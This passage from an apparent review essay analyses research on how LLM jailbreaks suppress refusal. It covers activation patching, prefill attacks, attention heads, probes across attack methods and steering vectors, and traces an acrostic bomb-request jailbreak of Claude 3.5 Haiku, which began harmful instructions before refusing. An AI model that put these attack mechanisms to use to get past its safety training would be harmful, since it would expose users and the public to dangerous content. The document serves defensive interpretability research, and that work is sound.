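The outcome measure can hide components too. Some heads in GPT-2 Small work against the right answer. In the swapped runs, the right answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of these heads when they measured probability. They found it with the logit difference, which has no such floor. Jailbreak research faces the same difficulty, because refusal is often very unlikely during a successful attack. A component that suppresses refusal further would be very hard to detect if researchers measured only the probability of refusing.

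But a patch can also raise the logit difference by damaging the model's output. In the example above, the jailbreak run had an LD of −2. A patch that scrambled the output, leaving the refusing and agreeing words equally likely, would give an LD of 0 and appear to restore a third of the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the score of each word separately and using several measures. They still trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

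### Refusal through a signal that never varied

Researchers often patch along a single direction instead of copying a whole activation, because they want to know what the model represents and not just where. If **v** is a vector of length one, patching from a source run into a target run along **v** gives

**x**′ = **x** + (*p*source − *p*target)**v**,

where **x** is the target run's activation and each *p* is the dot product of **v** with that run's activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't use.

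Suppose one component's activation has two coordinates, (*d*, *c*). The first, *d*, is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but no later part of the model uses it. Raising the second, *c*, causes refusal, but *c* is 0 on every natural input, so the model's actual refusals come from elsewhere in the model. Patching this component from a harmful request into a harmless one changes its activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0).

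| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *d* alone, (1, 0) | (2, 0) | None, because nothing reads *d* |
| *c* alone, (0, 1) | (0, 0) | None, because *c* is the same in both runs |
| Both, (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | Refusal, because *c* is now 1 |

In the last row, the source's dot product with **v** is 2/√2 = √2 and the target's is 0, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The runs differ only in *d*, but the patch affects refusal only through *c*. Someone who saw only the result would conclude that this direction carries the model's judgement of harm to its refusals.

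Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentence about John and Mary. They studied a block of 3,072 neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The block's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later computation. They used gradient descent to find the direction whose patch did most to make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the block's entire activation had slightly strengthened that preference.

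They then removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the rest of the model and patched along the remainder. This should have made little difference if the direction were a genuine pathway, but the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction they found in the residual stream passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

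In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The two-coordinate example shows why the definition is open to dispute. We can also describe the same activations using the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. A harmful request then has a component of √2 along each. The first component raises *c* by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so *c* stays at 0. Under this description, both directions carry information about harm and affect refusal, but their effects on refusal cancel until the patch changes one of the components.

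Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their own toy network are artificial for this reason. They think real models are unlikely to contain such cancelling pairs in as many places as the effect appears. Under either description, replacing (0, 0) with the whole of (2, 0) leaves *c* at 0, so this component's natural activity doesn't affect whether the model refuses. Patching the whole component is therefore a useful check on any result from a single direction, although a backup elsewhere in the model could hide the component's effect.

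The risk depends on how researchers find their direction. In the example, the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests is (2, 0), which points along *d* and has no effect when patched. A search for the direction with the largest effect would find (1, 1)/√2. This check is therefore more important for optimised refusal directions, like those of Wollschläger and colleagues, than for differences in means. Those directions lie in the residual stream, though, where Makelov and colleagues argue that the illusion is less likely.

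### A benign state restores refusal too

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ran many of these experiments on the prefill attack, which fixes the first words of the model's reply so that it starts by agreeing. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests when asked plainly and only 3 under attack. Kwon scored refusals by searching for set phrases, then checked a sample of 50 replies, in which 45 of the 48 non-refusals contained harmful material.

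A probe at the end of the prompt rated the requests the model answered under the attack just as harmful as the ones it refused when asked plainly. Kwon points out that the attack could not have changed this reading, because each token in these models draws only on the tokens before it, and words placed after the prompt cannot affect activations inside it. A causal explanation still has to show why the harm signal in the prompt doesn't lead to a refusal.

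Kwon first replaced the model's whole residual stream at the start of the reply with the average from harmful prompts. The refusal rate returned to between 97% and 100%, depending on the layer. Inserting the average from *harmless* prompts had the same effect at every layer tested, both in Qwen and in Phi-3-mini, a model from another family. The recovery in refusals is therefore not strong evidence that the attack works by displacing a harm signal.

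The effect may be a little more specific than the generic disruption Kwon describes. Both average states come from the end of a prompt, before any reply has begun, so inserting either one may erase the information that the reply has already begun to comply. The model can still access the harmful request through its attention heads, and it then refuses as usual. Inserting an arbitrary state of the same size would help distinguish this erasure from ordinary damage. Under either explanation, something other than a representation of harm in the inserted state caused the refusals to return.

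Kwon's other interventions left most of the state in place. The table gives refusal rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B under attack.

| Intervention | Refusals | Control | Refusals with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the first state with the average harmful state | 97–100% | Average harmless state | 97–100% |
| Add the harm direction, layer 12 | 48% | Random directions | 14% |
| Add the harm direction, layer 8 | 33% | Random directions | 16% |
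| Add the difference between refusing and complying states | 74% | Random direction | 0% |
| Cut early attention to the forced words | 24% | Cut as much attention elsewhere | 1% |

### How random is a random direction?

Kwon tested the harm direction by adding it to the activations throughout the reply. This is steering confined to the reply, not patching, because it doesn't copy anything from another run. At layer 12 it brought refusals to 48%, while 24 random directions of the same length averaged 14%. When Kwon computed the direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, the result was similar, at 42% against 13%. The effect was also fairly selective, causing refusals of only 12% of harmless requests. Adding the direction to the prompt as well raised refusals of harmless requests to 40%.

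Individual random directions brought refusals to anywhere between 0% and 60%, so at least one did better than the harm direction at layer 12. At layer 8, at least four of the 24 did better. If the harm direction were just another random direction, it would still come fifth or higher out of 25 about 20% of the time, so the evidence that harm specifically matters is weak at layer 8. We can't make the same calculation for layer 12 because Kwon lists individual results only for layer 8. Kwon's confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero at both layers, but they compare the harm direction with the *average* random direction, which is an easier test to pass.

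The fourth row of the table has a much cleaner control. Kwon averaged the model's states early in its replies when it refused, did the same when it complied under attack, and added the difference to the model's states during new attacks. Refusals rose from about 0% to 74%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. The result was similar on Phi-3-mini. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

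But this difference compares a model that is writing a refusal with one that is writing an answer, so it could contain the refusal's wording as well as whatever led to the refusal. Kwon similarly objects to a related experiment because an injected average tests what information is present, not what the model actively computes. The 74% shows that the added states are sufficient for refusal, but it doesn't show what the attack changed to prevent refusal.

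### The first half of the reply

Kwon also varied where in the reply the harm direction went. The test covered the forced words and the next 18 tokens.

| Positions where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| All | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Start of the reply only | 9% |
| All, at half strength | 0% |

Kwon concludes that the attack takes effect over more than one token early in the reply. This fits the idea that safety training mainly shapes a reply's first few words.

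Two differences between the halves complicate the comparison. Only the first half contains the forced words. When Kwon added the direction only to the tokens the model generated itself, refusals reached at most 3%, compared with 57% when the forced words were included. The intervention has to act on the forced words, and continuing it over the next few tokens makes it much more effective. The second half also begins after the model has written several words of an answer, so a correction there may come too late.

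Restoration also depended on the wording of the attack. The harm direction restored refusal 86% of the time after a very short agreeing phrase, but only 6% to 12% of the time after a longer phrase that committed the model to detailed instructions. The 48% at layer 12 therefore applies to one opening phrase at one strength, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. When Kwon let the replies vary, restoration fell from 50% to 21%.

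### The base-model control

The forced words might suppress something that safety training added to the model, or the model might be continuing the text it has been given, as any language model would. Patching the chat model can't easily distinguish these explanations, because under either one, weakening the influence of the forced words would weaken the attack.

Kwon weakened the jailbreak by blocking the attention heads from drawing on the forced words while the model generated the early part of its reply. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, which left that share at 50%. Cutting attention to the forced words while the model generated the later part of its reply had no effect either.

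Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which has gone through pretraining but not safety training. A base model has no trained refusals to restore, so Kwon measured harmful content instead.

| Model | No cut | Attention to forced words cut | Equal attention cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
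| Qwen2.5-7B base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The cut removed 65% of the harmful content in the small chat model and 61% in its base version, so the harmful content depends on the opening words about as much without safety training as with it. This is good evidence for one part of the competing-objectives hypothesis, that the tendency to continue an agreeable opening comes from pretraining.

Safety training may still play a part once the pull weakens. Kwon found that when the cut made the compliant continuation less likely, 24% of the lost probability went to words that begin refusals in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. This could reflect a refusal mechanism that the attack had been suppressing, or just the chat model's usual fallback when it has nothing else to continue. Kwon's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

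Most of these experiments used two models, with 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and harmful requests from a single dataset. The result changed somewhat in the 7-billion-parameter chat model, where the attack was weaker and cutting attention removed the harmful content but did not increase refusals. Kwon is a single independent researcher, and nobody else has yet reproduced the results. However, Kwon published the code and a list of every control with its outcome. About a third of the original claims failed or had to be weakened, including an earlier claim that refusal and harm were separate features.

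### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

Kwon's account leaves open which parts of the model produce the pull towards continuation. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* looks for them among the attention heads of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its "continuation-triggered" attack is a form of prefill attack that places an agreeing phrase at the start of the model's reply. The control is well matched, with the same phrase placed inside the user's message instead. On Llama 2, moving the phrase from the message to the reply raised the attack success rate from zero to between 16% and 58%, depending on the set of requests.

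They used patching to shortlist heads, then removed those heads one at a time during attacks. They called a head a safety head if removing it made attacks succeed more often, and a continuation head if removing it made attacks succeed less often. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 2 after they removed three heads of each kind.

| Request set | No change | Safety heads removed | Continuation heads removed | Random heads removed |
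|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

The random-head control shows that removing three heads at random is not enough to change the outcome. But the researchers had chosen and labelled the heads being tested by their effect on the same three sets of requests, so we would expect the other columns to move in the right directions partly because of that selection. Testing on new requests would have given a fairer estimate. The attack also kept most of its success after the researchers removed the three continuation heads, so those heads account for only part of it.

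The patching step has a further problem. The paper describes copying a head's activation from the jailbreak into the refused run, which tests necessity. It then scores each head by

*D*(refused, jailbreak) − *D*(refused, patched),

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. A high score is supposed to mean that the head brings the output back towards refusal. But if a head is irrelevant, copying its activation into the refused run changes nothing, so the second term is zero and the head gets a very high score. The formula makes sense only for copying in the opposite direction. Either the description or the formula must be wrong, so we can't tell whether the shortlist came from a test of necessity or sufficiency. The later removals don't depend on this, except through the choice of heads.

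Llama 2's safety heads also seem to help with recognising harm, while Qwen's seem to help with producing refusals. The researchers used a version of the reply-inversion task, in which the model answers "Yes" if a request is harmful. Removing Llama 2's safety heads cut accuracy on harmful requests from 89% to 51.5%. Removing Qwen's left accuracy at 97.1%, but amplifying those heads fivefold pushed the answers towards "No" and cut it to 44.6%.

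Kwon removed each head of Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time, and the model's refusal rate on plain requests never changed. Removing the entire first attention layer did eliminate the refusal phrases, but only because the model wrote gibberish. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Llama 2 results. A model that refuses a plain request by a wide margin can still refuse after losing one head's contribution, whereas a small change may change the outcome of an attack that succeeds only some of the time.

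In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues studied five models from the Llama and Vicuna families. They measured how strongly each head's output directly favours a refusing word over an agreeing one, without patching or removing anything. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 stood out for refusal and one in layer 26 for agreement. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* gives heads in layers 27 and 13 as its main examples in the same model. The two methods measure different effects, so the mismatch isn't surprising. A head in layer 13 could influence the reply through later layers without directly favouring any particular word.

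He and colleagues then recorded their two heads during seven kinds of jailbreak. They scaled the readings so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head scores 1 on harmless ones. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 0.98 | 1.00 |
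| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Automatically evolved role-play | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The table doesn't support He and colleagues' summary that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components. Adversarial suffixes and rewritten requests left the refusal head fully active, and the evolved role-plays barely affected the agreement head. Some of these prompts may have made the model refuse at first and then comply, a pattern described elsewhere in the paper.

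He and colleagues also report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between changes in the heads and a probe's tendency to classify a jailbreak as safe. We would expect some correlation even if neither measurement was related to why the attacks work, because the heads write into the residual stream that the probe reads, and the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the words that identified the heads.

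Patching could test these readings separately for each attack. If nested fiction works by suppressing the refusal head, copying in that head's activation from a run on the plain request should restore some refusals. The same patch should have almost no effect on the adversarial suffix, because the head is already as active there as when the model refuses.

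## Predicting attacks the explanation was not built on

Patching a refusal head into a known attack tests an explanation on a case that may have suggested it. A good explanation should also predict which attacks will work before anyone tries them. If jailbreaks succeed by weakening one internal signal, researchers who learn to measure that signal on role-play attacks should be able to predict from it which cipher attacks will succeed.

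Two groups have run such tests and reached opposite conclusions. One inferred that attacks work in different ways, because probes trained on known attacks often fail on new ones. The other found that a correction derived from one attack stops many others, and inferred that the attacks share a mechanism.

### Known attacks and new ones

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They sent the resulting 10,800 prompts (presumably including the 300 plain requests) to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An automatic grader marked each reply as a successful jailbreak or a failure. The researchers then trained probes to predict that verdict from the model's activation at the last token of the prompt.

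They gave the probes equal numbers of successes and failures. On new prompts from the same 35 methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% of the time on Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically under 70%, few probes exceeded 80%, and many did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only on Ministral, which the researchers describe as having no safety fine-tuning.

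Leaving a whole attack method out of training is a harder test because it removes a shortcut. Suppose attack A succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts and attack B in 20 of 100. A probe that only recognised the two templates could predict success for every A and failure for every B, and it would be right 80% of the time. New prompts that used the same templates wouldn't expose this, but a new attack would, because the probe wasn't trained on its template. Success rates did vary widely between methods in Kirch and colleagues' data, where the median method succeeded 4% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and the best one 40%. A useful baseline would be a predictor given only the name of the attack.

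A probe could still do well on this test by learning which requests a model tends to answer, because the same 300 requests appear under every method. Good performance on a new attack therefore wouldn't prove that the attack works like the old ones. The probes may also have done better on Ministral because its median success rate of 26% gave them many more successes to learn from.

How new an attack is depends on how researchers divide attacks into types. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a similar test that leaves out whole datasets of malicious prompts. Two of the 18 datasets were merged for this test because they used identical password-protection setups, and a classifier trained on one could have been tested on nearly the same thing in the other. Maple and colleagues use a taxonomy of seventeen mechanisms, grouped into eight categories and four families. Leaving out an entire family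 would be a much stricter test than leaving out one mechanism while closely related ones stay in the training data.

### Worse than guessing

A probe that has learned nothing useful should be right about half the time on a balanced test, so it's surprising that many probes scored lower. Some of these results could be noise. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack succeeded on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of the 300. If a balanced test set contained those 42 successes and 42 failures, guessing would score below 45% about one time in six.

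A probe can also score below chance because the feature it learned has the opposite effect in the new attack. Suppose longer role-plays succeed more often, but longer ciphers fail more often because the model loses track of them. A probe trained on role-plays might learn to predict success for long prompts and failure for short ones. If it is then tested on 50 long ciphers, of which 15 succeed, and 50 short ones, of which 35 succeed, it correctly predicts 15 successes among the long ciphers and 15 failures among the short ones, for an accuracy of 30%. Reversing its predictions would give 70%, so length is informative about ciphers too, but in the opposite direction.

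When a test set contains only one kind of prompt, a probe can score very low simply because it gives nearly every prompt the same label. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the probe that missed nearly all of HarmBench's harmful requests also classified 94.6% of an unfamiliar set of harmless prompts correctly, because it labeled nearly everything harmless. Its accuracy averaged over the two sets was about 48%, close to guessing.

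Kirch and colleagues conclude, in the version published in 2025, that different jailbreaks depend on "distinct internal mechanisms rather than a single universal direction." They acknowledge that there might be universal features their probes couldn't detect. The template shortcut could produce the same failures even if every attack worked through one mechanism, because a probe that relies on templates need not learn that mechanism. Their results are therefore strong evidence that these probes don't generalise, but only weak evidence that the attacks have different causes.

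### One vector against many attacks

The case for a common mechanism comes from steering experiments. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (final version 2026), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery studied 26 types of attack on seven models. For each type that worked, they computed the difference between the activations at the last token of the instruction with and without the attack, then averaged it over 282 requests to get what they call a jailbreak vector. They then subtracted each vector from the activations during successful attacks of every type, usually with 20 examples per type.

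The success rate of these examples was 100% by construction. The table gives their average success rate after steering on the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. For the third column, the researchers first removed each vector's component along a harmfulness direction.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Vectors without harm component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
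| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

The vectors transferred even between attacks that look very different. On three of the models, a vector from unreadable adversarial suffixes stopped every attack in the sample, including role-plays and requests for poems. The second and third columns suggest that much of the effect on the Vicuna and Qwen models came from restoring the harm signal. On MPT, the vectors worked almost as well without it, so anything the vectors share on that model is something else.

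The harmfulness direction also has a better control than many earlier directions. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words and sentence structure, so the direction is less likely to reflect only vocabulary. But adding the direction made models refuse harmless questions, so it could equally well be a refusal direction.

The researchers also found that the jailbreak vectors point in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Vectors from an Italian translation that didn't jailbreak the models, and from an unrelated happiness concept, were less similar. Removing the harm component greatly weakened the jailbreak vectors' effect on most models but barely reduced their similarity to one another, so much of what they have in common may have little to do with refusal. For example, they could be similar simply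 because most attacks wrap the request in extra instructions.

In 2024, Ball and colleagues wrote that the transfer "may indicate" similar internal mechanisms. They are similarly cautious in the final abstract, but in the introduction they "conclude" that different classes of jailbreak share a mechanism.

If that mechanism were harm suppression, the attacks that lower the harm reading most should generally work best, but they don't clearly do so. Requests for poems were among the attacks that lowered it most, yet they succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, compared with 97% for the most successful attack. Ball and colleagues accept that harm suppression is not the only component involved.

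### Different causes with a shared last stage

Ball and colleagues' vectors capture how adding an attack changes a request, whether or not the attack succeeds, while Kirch and colleagues' probes distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Both sets of results could be right if attacks begin in different ways but end by weakening the same refusal signal.

Suppose a model computes a harm signal and a persona signal, subtracts the second from the first, and refuses if the result is above 1. A cipher lowers the harm signal by hiding the harm, while a role-play leaves the harm visible and raises the persona signal.

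| Prompt | Harm | Persona | Refusal signal | Reply | Signal after adding 1.5 | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 2 | 0 | 2 | refuses | 3.5 | refuses |
| Cipher | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | answers | 2 | refuses |
| Role-play | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | answers | 2 | refuses |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | answers | 1.5 | refuses |

Steering the refusal signal stops both the role-play and the cipher, although they succeed for different reasons. A probe trained on role-plays could learn that a strong persona signal predicts success. It would then wrongly predict that the cipher fails, because the cipher has no persona. A probe trained on ciphers would wrongly predict that the role-play fails, because the role-play's harm signal is high.

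This account doesn't explain why the probes didn't learn to read the refusal signal itself, which would have let them work on both attacks. Kirch and colleagues trained the probes at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is easiest to read. Training may have favoured cues specific to the known attacks. The grading may also have contributed, because it counted vague and incoherent answers as failed attacks, along with refusals. A cipher can get past refusal and still fail because the model can't follow it, and a probe that reads only refusal wouldn't predict that failure.

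One could test the account by computing a refusal direction from plain requests alone and reading it during many types of attack. If the account is right, the reading should separate refused prompts from answered ones within every type, with useless answers counted separately from refusals. Chang and colleagues found an encouraging correlation between refusal readings and refusal rates, but they compared different models on the same prompt rather than different attacks on the same model.

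Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, offer some evidence about how attacks reach that stage. In two Llama models, they identified early attention heads that normally contribute to refusal but contribute much less during successful attacks. Suppressing eight of these heads raised the attack success rate on normally refused requests from 0% to over 95%. They describe this suppression as a sufficient pathway but "not necessarily the only pathway used by real attacks."

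Their evidence can't show whether every attack uses that pathway. They chose the heads by pooling successful attacks from several methods, including adversarial suffixes and rewriting by a second model, so a head could qualify even if only some methods suppressed it. A better test of a common mechanism would be to choose the heads using all but one method, then check whether the remaining method also suppresses them.

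### When steering stops everything

In the last row of the toy table, the steering that stops both attacks also makes the model refuse a harmless request. A vector that makes a model refuse everything would stop every jailbreak, so its success against one of them would not be evidence of how that attack works. This can easily happen in practice. Strong steering along any of Joad and colleagues' category-specific refusal directions made models refuse almost everything.

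The random vectors in Ball and colleagues' experiment rule out the simplest version of this worry. Steering with random vectors stopped between 29% and 43% of the attacks on the four models in the table, far fewer than the jailbreak vectors did, and some of the resulting answers no longer addressed the question. *Mood Matters* (2026) similarly attributes some of the refusals in its steering experiments to disruption, because almost any change to the residual stream can make a model refuse a borderline prompt.

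A random vector is still a weak comparison for a vector that may make the model refuse requests in general. The better test is to apply the same steering to harmless requests and see whether the model refuses them. Ball and colleagues tested the steered models on a multiple-choice exam, where accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points on the Vicuna and MPT models, 5 on the Llama models and 16 on Qwen. Qwen was also the model on which the vectors stopped almost every attack. But an exam could miss excessive refusal, because asking a model to answer with only a letter can suppress refusals, as Epifantsev and colleagues found.

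The amount of steering matters too. If an attack lowers a signal from 2 to 0.5, and returning it to 2 restores refusal, the drop is a plausible cause of the attack's success. If refusal returns only when the signal reaches 5, the steering may be overriding some other cause. Ball and colleagues gave all their vectors the same length, so they didn't match the correction to the change each attack made.

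The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests. This jailbroke the models substantially more often than adding a random vector did. It is better evidence about the attacks than the subtraction results because the researchers reproduced an attack's effect without its wording. A vector that only made models refuse more when subtracted could be the refusal vector with its sign reversed. But any vector that opposes refusal would also pass the addition test, so the test doesn't show that two attacks weaken refusal for the same reason.

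### Similar behaviour, different repairs

A repair is more informative if it works on some failures and not others. In *Behind Harmful Compliance* (originally titled *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*), Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of making a model unsafe by changing its weights. They trained some models to imitate harmful answers, rewarded others for producing them, and removed a refusal direction from the rest. All three methods produced nearly the maximum harmfulness score on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

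The researchers then restored the original refusal direction. As expected, this largely repaired the models from which they had removed it. It partly repaired the rewarded models and did almost nothing for the imitation-trained ones, which shows that models with similar harmful behaviour can respond differently to the same correction. The rewarded models also still judged harmful requests to be policy violations about as reliably as the originals did, while the imitation-trained models had largely lost this ability.

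Another of their tests had less consistent results. They asked the models to reflect on safety before answering and scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5.

| Model and training | Before reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rewarded | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, imitation | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, rewarded | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama, imitation | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Kabir and Tiganj say reflection had a negligible effect on the imitation-trained models. That is fair for Qwen, but on Llama reflection helped the imitation-trained model as much as the rewarded one. They acknowledge that they didn't fully match the training settings or repeat the runs with different random seeds, so some differences may come from how hard they trained each model.

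The results show that similar harmful behaviour is poor evidence of a common cause, and that a correction can distinguish between causes if it works in some cases but not others. They don't show that role-plays and ciphers work differently, because none of these models was tested with an ordinary jailbreak prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### Accurate without a cause

A predictor can pass a strict test without explaining why a jailbreak works. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts and tested them on datasets left out of training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. They cite earlier work in which leaving out whole datasets lowered AUC by 8 to 16 points compared with random splits.

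David and Fomin found that adding a short instruction to classify the message, and reading the activation after it, raised AUC by up to about 4 points. The improvement appeared in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama and Gemma, asking the model to label messages "A" or "B", with no meaning attached to the letters, worked about as well as asking it to label them malicious or benign. The improvement therefore didn't depend on naming harm, and David and Fomin say they do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness.

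To test whether the features their probes used to predict success also cause it, Kirch and colleagues altered activations until the probes predicted success or failure. Pushing towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and pushing towards failure reduced it. They tested this only on 100 plain requests, so the experiment shows that the altered features can affect compliance, but not whether any of the 35 attacks works by altering them. They also optimised the changes against the probe, and Makelov and colleagues showed that this kind of optimisation can activate pathways a model doesn't normally use.

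Research on which jailbreaks transfer between models also moves from prediction to intervention. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models, with ten replies to each prompt. They measured how similar two models were by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checking how often the same prompts had the most similar activations in both. For every pair of highly similar models, an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other fairly well.

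They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. This made the two models more similar, and attacks built for the trained model worked better on the model it imitated. The title of the 2026 conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, replaces "predict" with the more causal "emerges from". The experiment supports a causal link better than the original correlation did, but imitation training changes many things about a model, so something other than similarity may have made the attacks work better.

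The later abstract also reports that persona attacks transfer far more often than ciphers, and suggests that ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. A simpler possible explanation is that some of the other models can't decode the cipher. The similarity score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because it compares models only on harmless prompts and doesn't identify which part of either model an attack exploits.

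## Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Probes trained on known attacks often fail on new ones, so a single explanation may not fit every jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja argue that different attacks may suppress or strengthen different concepts inside the model, and that one attack may work for requests about violence but not hacking. They therefore look for local explanations, which each cover one successful prompt, rather than global ones, which cover them all. A local explanation can establish that a mechanism occurs, but not how often.

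### How an attribution graph works

In the best-known case report, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the internal steps that led a model to produce a particular token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

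A model's neurons are poor units for such a diagram because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's neurons from 30 million features. On average, only about 235 features are active at each token. A person can often describe what a feature responds to, such as the word "bomb" or harmful requests in general.

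For each prompt, the researchers replace the neurons with these features. They copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, from the original model. The features don't reproduce the neurons exactly, so "error nodes" add back the difference. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. A source feature *s* contributes

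contribution of *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

to a target feature *t*. Suppose a "bomb" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "harmful request" feature, while a "make" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 1.5 and 0.8. If the harmful-request feature switches on only above 2, neither is enough alone, but together they reach 2.3.

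Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep the most influential ones and group related features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they change features in that model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### A refusal that came late

The jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of several unrelated words. It told the model to put the letters together and immediately explain how to make a bomb. Haiku wrote the word and a sentence that began the instructions, then refused to continue. When asked plainly how to make a bomb, it refused from the first word.

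In the graph of the plain refusal, features for "bomb" and "make" combine to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for harmful requests, which promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

According to the graph, when the request was disguised, no feature represented the whole word before the model wrote it. Instead, separate features each promoted one letter. This fits Haiku's output, which nearly always had the first three letters right but misspelled the word about 10% of the time.

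The model still didn't refuse after writing the word. Two features related to harm or refusal were active at that point, but at only about 30% and 10% of their strength on the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not yet combined the bomb with the request for instructions. They tested this by switching on a "make a bomb" feature at the same point, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. Features for harmful requests became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Switching on features for bombs in general, at a range of strengths, never raised the probability of refusal above 6%.

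Comparing the two kinds of feature is the most informative test in the case, because both concern bombs but only one concerns making them. Adding the feature at ten times its usual strength weakens the evidence, because a signal that strong may override some other cause. A fairer test would add the feature at the strength it has during the plain request. A useful control would add a feature for making something harmless, also at ten times its usual strength.

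As Haiku began its instructions, the features for making a bomb rose to about 80% of the strength they had on the plain request, but the probability of starting a refusal at that point was only about 5%. A few words later, about 30% of continuations still avoided giving instructions, but once the model had named an ingredient, it nearly always finished the sentence or clause. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to pressure to write grammatical, consistent text. At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests and features for new sentences together promoted "However", and the model then refused.

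If the model needs a new sentence before it can refuse, removing sentence breaks should delay the refusal. The researchers told Haiku not to use punctuation, and it gave a somewhat longer harmful answer. This test doesn't depend on the replacement model, but the extra instruction could have affected the reply in other ways.

### What the graph leaves out

Another test gave different results depending on whether attention could change. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and kept the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly refused without first writing "However". When they let attention respond to the change, Haiku kept complying. The first result suggests that these features affect only the wording of the refusal, while the second suggests that the refusal depends on them. The second result is better evidence because attention can change in the real model. But the graph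 can't show how the refusal depends on these features, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

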